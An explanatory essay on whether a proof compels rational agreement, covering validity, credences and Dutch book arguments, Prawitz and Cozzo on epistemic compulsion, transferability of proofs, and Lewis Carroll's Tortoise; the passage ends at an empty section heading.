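# Must a proof compel rational agreement? Proof, Dutch books and rational belief

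## What are a proof, a belief and a Dutch book?

A proof is a chain of valid steps from accepted starting points to a conclusion. Mathematicians use proofs to establish theorems, and philosophers have long treated them as the clearest case of an argument that a reasonable person cannot reject. *Cogency and Context* (Cozzo, 2017) traces this idea to Plato's *Gorgias*, where Socrates compares orators' speeches with the arguments of arithmetic and geometry. An orator can convince an audience without giving it any knowledge, whereas a geometrical argument does both.

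Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, disagree about what goes wrong when someone follows a proof but refuses to accept its conclusion. Some philosophers think that such a person fails to respond to reasons that bind anyone who seeks the truth. Another account comes from probability theory. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in passing that a clever bettor could profit from anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Critics of both accounts object that nobody can tell from logic alone which belief to adopt.

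### Arguments and proofs

An argument consists of premises and a conclusion they are meant to support. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, the premises are that Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn and that she does not own a Honda. The conclusion is that she owns a Saturn.

A valid argument is one whose conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. The argument about Elizabeth is valid whatever she owns. If she owns only a bicycle, the first premise and the conclusion are both false, but the conclusion would still have to be true if both premises were. A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are true, so its conclusion is true too. An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion, so finding a fault in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false. For example, if Elizabeth owns both a Honda and a Saturn,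 the second premise is false but the conclusion is true.

Most logicians hold that validity depends only on an argument's form. Here the form is "A or B; not A; therefore B", and any two statements can replace A and B. A person can check the step without knowing anything about Elizabeth or cars.

A mathematical proof usually needs several such steps. Bates College's *Lesson Three* (2012) contains a short proof that the sum of any two even integers is even. By definition, an integer is even if it is twice some integer. Let m and n be even, so that m = 2j and n = 2k for some integers j and k. Then

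m + n = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k).

The sum of two integers is an integer, so j + k is an integer. Hence m + n is twice an integer, which is what "even" means. With 6 and 10, j is 3, k is 5, and the sum is 2 × 8. The proof covers every pair of even numbers, which checking pairs one at a time could never do, because there are infinitely many. It starts from the definition of "even" and some elementary rules of arithmetic. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of these or find fault with a step.

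In the sense used here, a proof's starting points are accepted but may be false. The proof is a sound argument only if they are true.

Proofs on paper leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step so that a machine can check it, and the check fails if any step is missing. Many mathematicians write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The Zuse Institute Berlin's beginners' guide to Lean (ZIB, 2024) uses the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. The user declares two integers, a and b, adds the hypotheses that each is even, and sets the goal `Even (a + b)`. The guide has the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. To replace it, the user takes from the hypotheses the integers j and k whose doubles are a and b, offers j + k as the integer whose double is a + b, and has Lean verify the equation.

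### Beliefs and credences

To believe something is to take it to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) notes that people can believe something without thinking about it, as they believe that they have heads. To disbelieve a claim is to take it to be false, and to suspend judgement is to remain undecided. Someone who resists a proof can therefore decline to believe the theorem without believing that it is false.

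Belief in this sense is all or nothing, while confidence comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Someone with credence 1 in a claim is certain that it is true, someone with credence 0 is certain that it is false, and someone with credence 0.5 considers the two equally likely. In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Jackson gives the example of believing both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, with a credence of about 0.9999 in the first and about 0.9 in the second.

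Believing something may be different from having a high credence in it, though some philosophers equate the two. A person with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the question as open. The same person may believe outright that their son is at school, with much less confidence. If both attitudes are reasonable, belief is not just high credence, and suspending judgement is different from having a credence of 0.5. Whether to accept the conclusion of a proof is usually a question about belief, while Dutch book arguments are about credences, so connecting the two takes an extra step.

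Credences are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of probability. Write P(A) for a person's credence in the claim A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three axioms:

- Non-negativity: no credence is below zero. In symbols, P(A) ≥ 0.
- Normalization: a tautology has credence 1. In symbols, if A is a tautology, P(A) = 1. A tautology is a statement that is true by its logical form alone, such as "it is raining or it is not raining".
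- Finite additivity: if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the two credences. In symbols, if A and B are incompatible, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

A claim and its denial are incompatible, and "A or not-A" is a tautology, so P(A) + P(not-A) = 1. Therefore, no coherent credence is greater than 1.

The axioms also connect credences with valid arguments. Suppose B follows from A. Then A and not-B cannot both be true, and additivity gives P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A) + 1 − P(B). This total cannot exceed 1, so P(A) cannot exceed P(B). A coherent person is therefore at least as confident of a valid argument's conclusion as they are that all its premises are true. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that both premises about Elizabeth are true needs a credence of at least 0.8 that she owns a Saturn.

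Philosophers disagree about which truths the normalization axiom should cover. The theorem about even numbers is not a tautology in the narrow sense, so the axiom as it stands does not fix a credence for it. Some versions extend the axiom to every necessary truth, and philosophers normally count mathematical theorems among these. Under those versions, a child who has never seen the proof is incoherent unless she is already certain of the theorem.

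### The price of a bet

Consider a bet that pays $1 if a certain restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. Someone who thinks the restaurant three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. For this person the average payoff of the bet, weighted by credence, is

0.75 × $1 + 0.25 × $0 = $0.75.

So 75 cents is the most the person should pay for the bet. At 70 cents they would expect to gain 5 cents on average, and at 80 cents to lose 5 cents. They should also be willing to sell the bet for 75 cents or more, which means taking the money now and paying $1 if the restaurant turns out to be open.

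In general, if someone's credence in a claim is x, then $x is the highest price at which to buy a $1 bet on it and the lowest at which to sell one. A buyer at that price gains $(1 − x) if the claim is true and loses $x if it is false, and the seller's gains and losses are the reverse. Selling the bet for $x is therefore equivalent to buying a $1 bet on the claim's denial for $(1 − x). For example, someone who sells the restaurant bet for 75 cents gains 75 cents if the restaurant is closed and loses 25 cents if it is open, and so does someone who pays 25 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is closed.

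The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* rejects defining a person's credence as a betting price, the price at which they are indifferent between buying and selling a bet. One of its examples is a person who is confident that they will buy no bets today. They should not pay 90 cents for a bet on that claim, because buying it would make the claim false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a simpler example, in which someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse a bet at a low price despite being very confident of winning it. The $1 bet works best as an idealisation, for a person who cares only about the money at stake and whose credences do not change when they buy or sell.

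A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose a person money however things turn out, even though each bet is acceptable to them at the price their credences imply. According to the Dutch book theorem, a bookie (the imagined opponent who offers the bets) can construct a Dutch book against anyone whose credences are incoherent.

### Three claims about proof and belief

Philosophers who discuss the authority of proof tend to rely on one or more of three claims.

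**A proof works by compelling a rational mind.** Cozzo calls this force epistemic compulsion, and holds that anyone who accepts the premises of an inference with this force and aims at truth must accept its conclusion. He quotes the logician Dag Prawitz, who holds that anyone who has accepted the premises of a valid inference must accept its conclusion "on pain of irrationality". Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* introduces beginners to the same idea, that a deductive argument succeeds when whoever accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. On this view, the force comes from the inference and the wish to know the truth, not from penalties.

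**Disagreeing with a proof is irrational because it can lose you money.** Suppose a person is certain of all the premises of a proof but less than certain of its conclusion. Their credences are incoherent because P(A) is greater than P(B), where A is the premises taken together and B is the conclusion that follows from them. A bookie can exploit this. Philosophers have often used the Dutch book argument to claim that incoherent credences are irrational because they can lead to bad consequences, though scholars still argue over whether Ramsey meant it that way. One worry is that a possible loss of money looks like a practical reason, and belief seems to call for a different kind of reason.

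**Validity alone does not settle what to believe.** Suppose a neighbour believes both premises about Elizabeth and concludes that she owns a Saturn, but Elizabeth then says she has never owned one. The argument is still valid, but the neighbour can sensibly give up a premise, and perhaps conclude that there is a Honda after all. This option is central to the philosopher Gilbert Harman's objections to the idea that logic governs reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* discusses these objections at length. The neighbour cannot sensibly keep both premises and reject the conclusion, but can avoid this either by accepting the conclusion or by giving up a premise.

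A person can hold any one of these claims and reject the other two. A story about Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, is a convenient test case. MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, reproduces it from the biography by his friend John Aubrey. At forty, Hobbes found Euclid's *Elements* lying open at the Pythagorean theorem in a gentleman's library, and swore that the theorem was impossible. He read the proof, which referred him to an earlier one, which referred him to another, until he was "demonstratively convinced of that truth". Hayes (2007), in *Foolproof*, is unsure whether any of this happened, but uses the story to illustrate how proof is supposed to work, with a reader convinced against his will.

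In a version of the story with a different ending, Hobbes follows every step back to the axioms and still believes them, but he also still calls the theorem impossible. A geometer, a gambler and a sceptic are in the library with him.

The geometer thinks that Hobbes has failed as a reasoner. He believes the axioms and has seen that the steps are valid, so she thinks he must believe the theorem if he cares about truth. Her criticism does not depend on betting. She also rejects the suggestion that he might reconsider an axiom, because she thinks people ought to believe whatever follows from what they already believe.

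The gambler doesn't think the steps of a proof compel agreement. He thinks a person could understand them, care about truth and still not be persuaded. His objection is that Hobbes's prices for bets on the axioms and the theorem leave Hobbes open to a certain loss. He agrees with the geometer that Hobbes ought to believe whatever follows from his beliefs, but his reason is to avoid that loss. This may be too quick, since Hobbes could avoid the loss equally well by lowering his price on an axiom.

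To the sceptic, the proof establishes only that the axioms cannot all be true if the theorem is false. Hobbes should therefore give something up, but the sceptic denies that aiming at truth obliges Hobbes to give up his doubts about the theorem in particular. The sceptic also thinks that a bookie's profits are not evidence that the theorem is true. One of the axioms, Euclid's parallel postulate, was worth doubting. The Pythagorean theorem depends on it, and nineteenth-century mathematicians worked out geometries without it in which the theorem is false.

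## In what sense does a proof compel?

The geometer tells Hobbes that he must believe the theorem, but Hobbes goes on doubting it. The proof evidently doesn't make refusal impossible, so anyone who thinks that proofs compel has to explain what kind of force they mean. Some philosophers go further and hold that having this force is what makes an argument a proof.

### Three kinds of compulsion

Cozzo separates epistemic compulsion from two other ways in which an inference can push someone to a conclusion. One is automatic compulsion. Someone who sees a picture of a scowling woman feels at once that she is angry, without having decided anything. Such quick inferences often go wrong. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer that leaps to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair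 $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars, then

b + (b + 1) = 1.10,

so b = 0.05 and the ball costs 5 cents.

Seductive-rhetorical compulsion works through the emotions. The Greek orator Gorgias defended Helen, who left her husband and sailed to Troy after hearing a speech by the Trojan prince Paris. Gorgias argued that she did not deserve her bad reputation, because the speech was too powerful to resist. Helen made a conscious choice, unlike the person who blurts out "10 cents". But Cozzo imagines that she chose because of the beauty of the words, Paris's looks and the hope of a happy life, none of which had much to do with whether he was telling the truth.

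Epistemic compulsion also leaves room for choice, but it binds only people who want the truth. In Plato's dialogue, Socrates tells Gorgias that their discussion can go on only if both of them would be pleased to be refuted. A person who just wants to win can ignore the better argument. Cozzo quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's reply to the idea that a chain of inferences compels him: "After all I can presumably go as I choose!" The "must" is like the one in "you must turn left if you want the station". Hobbes could escape it by not caring whether the theorem is true, though he presumably did care, since he swore that it was impossible.

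These kinds of compulsion can be hard to tell apart by how they feel. The wrong price for the ball, for example, feels more obvious than the right one. Feeling forced to a conclusion is therefore poor evidence that one ought to accept it, and anyone who defends epistemic compulsion needs some other account of which inferences one ought to accept.

### Prawitz on grounds

Prawitz says that we must accept a valid inference "on pain of irrationality", and his later work tries to explain why refusing one would be irrational. According to Cozzo's *Inference and Compulsion*, Prawitz starts from the experience of "seeing" that a conclusion must be true given the premises. He calls this the necessity of thought and wants to replace the metaphor of seeing with something exact.

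He does so with the notion of a ground, which is what a person has when they are justified in making a judgement. Watching the sun go down gives someone a ground for judging that the sun is setting, and doing a sum gives them a ground for judging that 17 + 25 = 42. An inference is then an operation on grounds. Suppose that α₁, …, αₙ are grounds for the premises A₁, …, Aₙ. To draw the conclusion B is to apply an operation Φ to them, and the inference is valid if the result

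Φ(α₁, …, αₙ)

is a ground for B.

The simplest cases show how this could explain compulsion. A ground for "Elizabeth owns a Honda and a Saturn" consists of a ground for her owning a Honda and a ground for her owning a Saturn. The operation that leads to "Elizabeth owns a Saturn" picks out the second part. Anyone who has a ground for the premise already has all they need for the conclusion, so they would be ignoring their own evidence if they accepted the premise but not the conclusion.

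Prawitz (2024), in *The Validity of Inference and Argument*, points out that if the steps of a proof only had to be valid in the usual sense, no proof would ever need more than one. A geometer could write down the axioms, write the Pythagorean theorem underneath and stop. That step is valid in the usual sense, but it would not persuade Hobbes, and it shouldn't. Prawitz therefore wants to define a stricter notion, immediate validity, which a step has when it needs no further steps to support it.

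If a step is immediately valid whenever some operation turns any grounds for its premises into a ground for its conclusion, then any step whose premises can have no grounds is automatically valid. This problem is known as vacuous validity. Take the premise that there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that x³ + y³ = z³, and infer a contradiction from it in a single step. One case of Fermat's Last Theorem is that no such numbers exist, so nobody can have a ground for the premise. It is then trivially true that every ground for the premise yields a ground for the conclusion, because there are no grounds for the premise, and the step counts as valid. Yet it takes a long argument to refute the premise, and a reader who has not seen that argument is under no pressure to find the premise absurd. *Proofs, Grounds and Empty Functions* (2021) finds this problem both in Prawitz's theory of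 grounds and in his earlier theory of proofs. It adds that Prawitz himself recognises that the problem blocks a satisfactory explanation of epistemic compulsion.

Prawitz now adds a condition. It must appear directly from the meanings of the sentences, without further inferences, that anyone with grounds for the premises can have a ground for the conclusion. This excludes the step about cubes. But "appears directly" is vague, as Prawitz admits, and this part of the definition has to explain why a proof compels. The account is also circular, because the ground for a mathematical statement is normally a proof of it, a proof consists of valid inferences, and Prawitz explains valid inferences by appeal to grounds. He once hoped to avoid the circle by treating grounds as a kind of mathematical object, but he no longer considers that approach promising. His working assumption is that valid inference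 and proof depend on each other, so he states principles that connect them instead of trying to define one first.

Cozzo has a different worry, about false premises. Suppose Elizabeth secretly owns a Honda. The neighbour who believes that she doesn't has no genuine ground for that premise, so there is nothing to which the operation can be applied. But the neighbour is under as much pressure to conclude that she owns a Saturn as they would be if the belief were true. In Prawitz's 2024 version, validity belongs to a general pattern of inference and depends on what would happen given any grounds for the premises. This partly answers the objection, because the neighbour can recognise the pattern without having the grounds.

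Cozzo also thinks that Prawitz leaves out other people. In Cozzo's account, an inference compels in a setting if the people there aim at truth and the inference stands up to every objection they raise. The same inference can compel in one century but not in another. Medieval scholars accepted the argument that all fishes have backbones, all fishes are aquatic, and therefore some animals with backbones are aquatic. In modern logic, "all fishes have backbones" counts as true if there are no fishes, so the premises could be true and the conclusion false. One might reply that logicians have changed what they mean by "all" rather than found a mistake. Cozzo would still say that the medieval reader had to accept the inference and that a modern reader who rewrites the sentences in the usual modern way does not.

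### Convincing an expert

Mathematicians apply something like Cozzo's test whenever they review each other's work. In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) proposes that they accept only transferable proofs. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. The expert may have to fill some gaps but does not have to trust the author.

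Easwaran introduced the idea to answer the philosopher Don Fallis, who could see no good reason for mathematicians to reject strong probabilistic evidence. The best example is a test for prime numbers by Gary Miller and Michael Rabin. To test a large number n, a mathematician picks smaller numbers at random and does a quick calculation with each. If n is prime, none of the calculations will show that it is composite (not prime). If n is composite, the calculation will show this for at least three quarters of the smaller numbers. The chance that a composite number passes k random trials is therefore at most (1/4)ᵏ, which for 15 trials is less than one in a billion. Fallis pointed out that mathematicians accept very long proofs that are much more likely than that to contain an error, yet refuse to count the result of this test as a proof.

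In Easwaran's view, the test differs from an ordinary proof because the reader can't check that the numbers were chosen at random. The author knows that she picked them at random, so she has excellent reason to believe that n is prime. The reader sees only a printed list and has to take her word for how she chose it. Even if n were composite, a dishonest author could often find a hundred numbers for which n passes the test, and the list would look the same. An ordinary proof doesn't require the reader to trust its author, since the reader can verify each step. A suspicious reader can run the test again with fresh numbers, but Easwaran regards that as new evidence and not as the author's proof.

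In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis accepts that the goals of the whole community matter, but argues against Easwaran that the goals transferability serves cannot explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely. Easwaran leaves open whether they should reject them. Scientists regularly rely on one another's reports of experiments and learn a great deal that way.

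Transferability fits the idea of epistemic compulsion well, because it separates the force of the steps from the authority of the person who wrote them. The blog post *Deductive proofs* (2012) links it to a proof's "built-in opponent", an imagined reader who looks for a way to avoid the conclusion. Hobbes in the library, as Aubrey tells the story, is this sort of reader. He had no reason to trust Euclid and didn't need one to accept the proof.

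### Why mathematicians agree

If steps can convince readers in this way, mathematicians should agree easily, and they mostly do. The philosopher Jody Azzouni considers how strange this is in a chapter of Hersh's anthology *18 Unconventional Essays on the Nature of Mathematics* (2006). People differ enormously in what they eat, how they dress and what they believe about the gods, but hardly at all in how they add. Philosophers have imagined people who add normally up to some point and then follow a different rule while insisting that they are doing the same thing as before, but nobody has met such a person.

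Azzouni is more struck by how mathematicians deal with mistakes. In most practices, a mistake that enough people make becomes the new practice. Languages, for example, change partly because children mishear their elders. Mathematicians also make mistakes constantly, and sometimes build on one for years before anybody notices. But when someone finds the error, mathematicians give up the results that depended on it, and no rival school forms around the mistake.

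In 2011, Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, announced a proof that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. Terence Tao pointed out an error within days, and Nelson withdrew the claim. Cognition and Culture's *Why do mathematicians always agree?* reports that the philosopher Catarina Novaes used the episode to support Azzouni's view that neither coercion nor social interest produces mathematicians' agreement. Mathematicians judge an argument by examining it, whoever wrote it.

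One rival explanation is social training. Azzouni replies that parents also train their children in table manners and religion, which vary from one society to the next. Another explanation is that people who add wrongly lose money to people who add correctly, so deviant arithmetic dies out. Azzouni considers this naive, because plenty of foolish and dangerous customs, in medicine for example, have flourished and left traces in the historical record. If the danger of being cheated were all that kept people adding alike, historians should be able to find some societies that added differently and lost money as a result. This makes financial loss an unlikely explanation of why proofs convince people. It doesn't refute the Dutch book argument, which is about whether a pattern of credences is irrational, not how people came to avoid it.

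In a 2004 paper, Azzouni explained mathematicians' agreement about proofs by proposing that an ordinary proof indicates that a formal proof exists. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, explain why this view is attractive: mathematicians agree about which proofs are correct because those are the ones that successfully point to a formal proof. But hardly anyone writes the formal proof, and it is hard to see how an unwritten proof could cause two people to agree. Azzouni later gave up this version of his view.

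In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) report that mathematicians strongly agreed that typical proofs using standard methods were valid. There was no such consensus about more controversial proofs, such as those that rely on inferences from a picture, and the mathematicians knew that colleagues might judge these differently. A proof seems to compel most reliably when its readers already agree about which kinds of step to allow.

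### Must a good argument convince everyone?

Philosophers have often wanted their arguments to work like proofs. The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought this a strange ambition. Schmidtz (2002), in *Robert Nozick*, discusses the passage in which Nozick complains that philosophy is "carried on as a coercive activity". Children think arguing means shouting and getting angry, and Nozick suspects they are nearly right, because a philosopher with a strong argument tries to force a belief on someone whether or not that person wants it.

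Nozick also noticed how little power philosophers have to force agreement. Anyone willing to be called "irrational" can happily keep their old belief. Perhaps, he joked, philosophers need arguments so powerful that a person who refuses the conclusion dies. He preferred to present his thoughts for readers to consider alongside their own, without seeking their agreement.

The joke is a fair challenge to Prawitz, since it is not obvious what the pain in "on pain of irrationality" is. One answer is to find a worse penalty, and the gambler proposes losing money. Cozzo answers that epistemic compulsion does not depend on penalties. In his view, someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true has what they were looking for once they see that it follows from things they accept. Nozick can agree and still dislike the way philosophers use arguments on people who never asked for them. Schmidtz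 wonders whether Socrates was the patriarch of coercive philosophy, which is awkward for Cozzo because Socrates is his model of a willing truth-seeker.

The demand that a good argument convince everyone who understands it is too strong, because a person can fully understand an argument and still doubt a premise. Restricting the demand to people who accept the premises makes it too weak, since "Elizabeth owns a Saturn, therefore Elizabeth owns a Saturn" would then count as a good argument. A useful standard has to specify the audience and what they believe beforehand.

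Peter van Inwagen offered such a standard in *The Problem of Evil* (2006). He imagines a debate before an ideal audience, whose members are highly intelligent and rational and have as much time as they need. They start out neutral about the disputed claim and want to reach a view on it, but they don't mind which. One debater argues for the claim, and an equally able opponent raises every objection that might block the argument. The argument succeeds if it convinces the audience. Van Inwagen chose a neutral audience because it would be unreasonable to expect an argument to convert committed opponents. Even so, he doubted that any argument for a substantial philosophical conclusion would meet this standard.

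Ordinary mathematical proofs pass the test easily, partly because the audience can be expected to accept their premises. An audience that was neutral about the Pythagorean theorem but doubted the parallel postulate could remain neutral after reading Euclid's proof, even though nothing is wrong with its steps. The test is also all or nothing. An argument that raised every listener's credence from 0.5 to 0.8 might not produce belief, and it would then fail even though the audience had learned something from it.

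Philosophers call an argument "knockdown" if it leaves no reasonable way to resist its conclusion. David Lewis, like van Inwagen, thought philosophy has almost none. He held that defenders of a philosophical theory can nearly always save it from refutation by accepting some unwelcome consequence, and that people can disagree about whether the theory is worth keeping on those terms. He allowed that Kurt Gödel and Edmund Gettier might have refuted theories conclusively. Nathan Ballantyne, in "Knockdown Arguments" (2014), and John Keller, in "On Knockdown Arguments" (2015), debated what such an argument would have to be like and whether philosophers have any. Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly took up van Inwagen's side of the matter in "Are There Any Successful Philosophical Arguments?" (2017).

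Calling an argument "knockdown" could mean that nobody who understands it resists it, or that nobody can reasonably resist it. On the first reading, a single stubborn philosopher can prevent any argument from being knockdown by refusing to accept it. On the second, that philosopher may simply be mistaken, so a survey of opinion will not settle whether an argument is knockdown. The second reading is closer to what Prawitz and Cozzo mean by compulsion. It also makes it harder to establish that there are no knockdown arguments, because persistent disagreement would no longer be enough.

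Gettier's argument shows that philosophy differs from mathematics mainly in lacking a stock of premises that everyone accepts. In 1963 he argued against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief by describing people who have good reasons for a belief that turns out to be true only by luck. Most readers judge that these people lack knowledge, and for those readers Easwaran considers the argument as transferable as any in mathematics. The step from the examples to the conclusion is as good as a step in Euclid. Some experimental philosophers, however, have argued that such judgements depend partly on culture. A reader who didn't share Gettier's judgement about the examples would have no reason to accept his conclusion, and it isn't clear that such a reader would be irrational.

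### A convincing fallacy and an unreadable proof

Suppose, then, that an argument is a proof if and only if it compels agreement, meaning that it convinces everyone who understands it, accepts its starting points and aims at truth. Two kinds of case raise problems for this definition.

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a gap in it. They now say that Kempe never had a proof, even though the theorem turned out to be true. If convincing every competent reader were what makes an argument a proof, he would have had one for eleven years and then lost it.

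Easwaran deals with such cases by requiring the gaps in a proof to be valid as well as convincing. His reason is that all the experts in a field may once have been mistaken about some of their methods, perhaps in early nineteenth-century analysis. Cozzo similarly distinguishes an inference that compels in one setting from a valid inference, which stays compelling from one setting to the next. Kempe's argument compelled his contemporaries but was never valid. This description is sensible, but it leaves open why some arguments stay compelling. The obvious answer is that their conclusions do follow, so there is no good objection to find.

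The opposite case is a correct proof that nobody can follow. A mild example is the proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, a central result in algebra. It fills around 10,000 pages by dozens of mathematicians, and Easwaran notes that no one person has been able to follow all of it. He still counts it as transferable, because an expert would not have to take any particular step on trust. A computer could produce a chain of valid steps so long that no team of people could get through it in a lifetime. Nobody could be convinced by following its steps, so it would not be a proof on the proposed definition.

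Weatherall and Wolfson come close to welcoming that result. Writing about AI systems that prove theorems, they argue that a correct proof no human can understand contributes nothing to mathematicians' goal of understanding mathematical structures. But they still say that such a proof establishes its theorem. Their complaint is about its value, and an argument can be a proof even if it is worthless to its readers.

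It can be hard to tell an unreadable proof from a failed one. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki claimed to have proved the abc conjecture, a major open problem about how addition and multiplication are related. Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023) describes an argument of more than 500 pages that nearly all mathematicians found impossible to understand. Years later, two mathematicians said they had found a gap. Readers who couldn't follow the argument could not tell from their own confusion whether the fault was theirs or Mochizuki's. If the proof were written in a formal language, a computer could check whether it was valid, but the check would not help readers follow it.

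A defender of the definition can appeal to an ideal reader who has unlimited patience and never makes mistakes. That reader would have caught Kempe's mistake and would finish the computer's proof, so the definition seems to classify both arguments correctly. But such a reader accepts an argument precisely when each step is valid, so the definition gives the right answers because validity determines what the reader accepts. Compulsion is the effect that valid steps have on a reader who can follow them and cares about the truth.

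Prawitz has the best reply to this, though it covers only the simplest steps. He thinks the rules for a word like "or" help fix its meaning. Part of knowing what "A or B" means is knowing that anyone with a ground for A may assert "A or B". If so, nobody can understand "A or B" without knowing that the step to it from A is valid. If someone accepted A and aimed at the truth but rejected "A or B", we would have reason to doubt that they understood "or". But the tortoise in a story by Lewis Carroll appears to understand a step about as simple as this one and still refuses to take it.

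## Can a rational person refuse a valid step?

Lewis Carroll was the pen name of Charles Dodgson, who taught mathematics at Oxford. His story dates from 1895. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagines a conversation between the Greek warrior Achilles and a tortoise he has just overtaken in a race. They discuss the first proposition in Euclid, which shows how to draw a triangle with three equal sides on a given line. Draw a circle around each end of the line, with the line itself as the radius, and join both ends to a point where the circles cross. Each new side is a radius, so each is as long as the original line. The Tortoise picks out the last step:

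- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise suggests that two sorts of reader might resist Z. One doubts A or B but agrees that if both are true, Z must be true. The other accepts A and B but does not accept that Z follows from them. Achilles thinks both readers should give up Euclid and take up football. The Tortoise then asks Achilles to treat it as the second kind of reader and to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

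Achilles asks it to grant the connection. The Tortoise agrees, provided that he writes it in his notebook:

- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

Now, says Achilles, it must accept Z. But the Tortoise has not yet granted that Z must be true if A, B and C all are, so Achilles asks for that too:

- D: If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants D and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles warns that logic will take it by the throat and tell it that it has no choice. Anything logic tells it is worth writing down, the Tortoise replies, and it dictates another line:

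- E: If A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

Some months later Achilles has nearly filled the notebook. By the Tortoise's count they have written down a thousand and one steps and have several million to go.

### Why another premise doesn't help

Z already followed from A and B, so C cannot be false when A and B are true. Adding C therefore rules out no possibilities that A and B had not already ruled out, and the same is true of D and E. The Tortoise believes everything Achilles asks it to, apart from Z, but it never infers a new belief from the ones it has.

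The pattern is the same at every stage. Let N be everything in the notebook so far. Achilles wants the Tortoise to infer Z from N, so he adds "if N, then Z". The Tortoise now has to infer Z from N and "if N, then Z" by modus ponens, the rule that allows a person to infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". If the Tortoise were willing to use modus ponens, the conversation would have ended at C. Since it isn't, it won't infer Z however many conditionals Achilles adds.

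Achilles also makes an early mistake when he agrees that a reader who doubts C is under no "logical necessity" to accept Z. He should have denied this, because Z follows from A and B whether or not the reader has noticed. Denying it would have spared him from adding more and more premises to his notebook, but it would not have made the Tortoise accept Z.

The gambler could not argue the Tortoise into agreement either. He could tell it that anyone with particular betting prices will lose money, and that it has those prices. The Tortoise could accept both claims and still refuse to conclude that it will lose money, though refusing would not prevent the loss.

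Carroll received no replies during his lifetime. *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Abeles and Moktefi's introduction to a collection of essays on the story, reports that philosophers have since discussed it for more than 120 years without agreeing on a solution. They may disagree partly because some are explaining what the Tortoise lacks while others are explaining why it ought to accept Z.

### Rules and premises

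The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle retold the story in 1946 with a pupil in place of the Tortoise. The pupil accepts each conditional the teacher supplies but never draws the conclusion. The blog post *Ryle's Lewis Carroll Argument* (2012) quotes Ryle's description of him: "He considers reasons, but he fails to reason." Ryle thought that knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to move from acknowledging some truths to acknowledging others, rather than knowing an extra truth, and that a teacher can't give a pupil this ability just by teaching him more truths.

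Formal proofs support his point. In Lean, if `h` is a hypothesis that P implies Q and `p` is a hypothesis that P is true, a user can prove Q by writing `h p`. This works because Lean's programmers built the rule into the proof checker. If they had left it out, no additional hypothesis could replace it, because a system with axioms and no rules proves nothing beyond the axioms.

This explains why the notebook is useless, but not why the pupil ought to have the ability he lacks. People can also be fluent in bad inferences. Someone might habitually infer "it rained" from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet", forgetting that a street cleaner could have wet it. In a sense they know how to make that inference, but they would be better off without the habit.

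It also isn't clear that the Tortoise is like Ryle's pupil, since it argues rather well. After dictating E, it points out that it needn't grant Z until it has granted E, and concludes, "So it's quite a necessary step". It draws conclusions from conditionals whenever they help its case, which suggests that it can use modus ponens and is choosing not to use it here.

### Understanding the words

Prawitz's point about "or" suggests a different reply. Perhaps part of understanding "if" is being ready to use modus ponens. On this view, a Tortoise that isn't ready to infer Z from A, B and C has not accepted C, but only approved of the sentence that states it. If the Tortoise does understand C, it is pretending to refuse Z. Either way, it is not a rational reader who accepts all three premises and sincerely refuses the conclusion.

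One problem with this reply is that people can give a word bad rules. The logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" to show this. Its rules let a person infer "P tonk Q" from P, and Q from "P tonk Q". Someone who starts with "Elizabeth owns a Honda" can therefore infer "Elizabeth owns a Honda tonk the moon is made of cheese", and then "the moon is made of cheese". If the rules that give a word its meaning were automatically good, anyone could use "tonk" to prove anything.

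Even if "tonk" is gibberish, some meaningful words also come with unjustified inferences. In *Blind Reasoning*, a debate with Williamson about how meaning could justify inference, Paul Boghossian gives the example of the insult "boche". People who use it are willing to go from "he is German" to "he is boche", and from "he is boche" to "he is cruel". Their sentences make sense, but how they use a word doesn't justify anyone in believing that Germans are cruel. Anyone who defends modus ponens by appeal to the meaning of "if" has to explain why the meaning of "if" can justify an inference when the meaning of "boche" can't.

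### Blind but blameless

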